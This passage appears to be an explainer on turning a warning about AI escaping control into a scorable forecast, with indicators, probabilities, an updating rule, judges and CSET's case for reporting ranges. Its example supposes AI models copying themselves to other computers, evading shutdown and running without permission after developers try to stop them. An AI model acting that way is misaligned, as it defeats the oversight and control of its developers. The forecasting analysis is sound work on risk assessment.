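| Intermediate indicator | By 30 June 2027, METR or a government institute reports that a publicly available model, without instructions to do so, copied itself to another computer and evaded shutdown in at least 5% of trials of a test. Probability: 25%. |
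| Outcome | Between 1 July 2027 and 31 December 2028, an AI system runs for at least seven days on computers it has no permission to use, after its developer has tried to stop it. Probability: 10%. |
| Harm | If that happens, the escaped system causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Probability: 5%. |
| Revision condition | On 1 July 2027, raise the 10% to 28% if the indicator has occurred, or cut it to 4% if it hasn't. |
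| Judges | Three named people, at least one of them a sceptic, use reports published by 30 June 2029. If there is no report of an escape, the answer is no. |

The current forecast should equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. With a 25% chance that the forecast rises to 28% and a 75% chance that it falls to 4%, the average is (0.25 × 0.28) + (0.75 × 0.04) = 0.10, which matches the original forecast. A forecaster whose numbers don't add up this way expects, on average, to revise the forecast in a particular direction and should change it now. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data from the debate, likewise contains each participant's conditional forecasts.

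Outsiders can learn something from the indicator within seven months. Suppose a sceptic gives it a 5% chance, and an onlooker initially trusts the sceptic and the worried forecaster equally. If the indicator occurs, the onlooker should become 83% confident in the worried forecaster's view. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall from 50% to 44%.

Separating harm from escape also shows that this forecaster sees only a 0.5% chance (10% × 5%) of an escape that does serious damage in the period. A reader of the original warning, "AI will soon escape control," would probably have guessed far more. If an escape does little damage, the forecaster gets credit for predicting the escape but can't claim to have been right about a disaster.

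Companies may hide an escape, and the entry resolves as "no" if nobody reports one, so the rules favour the sceptic. The definition also excludes a gradual loss of control in which governments and companies willingly hand decisions to AI, so anyone who fears that needs a separate entry.

A single percentage can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. One side has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends methods that report both the lower and upper figures. A forecaster could add a range to the entry, such as 2% to 30%, and still use the 10% for scoring. A wide range would show readers that the forecaster is mostly guessing,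 which they need to know before they act on the forecast.
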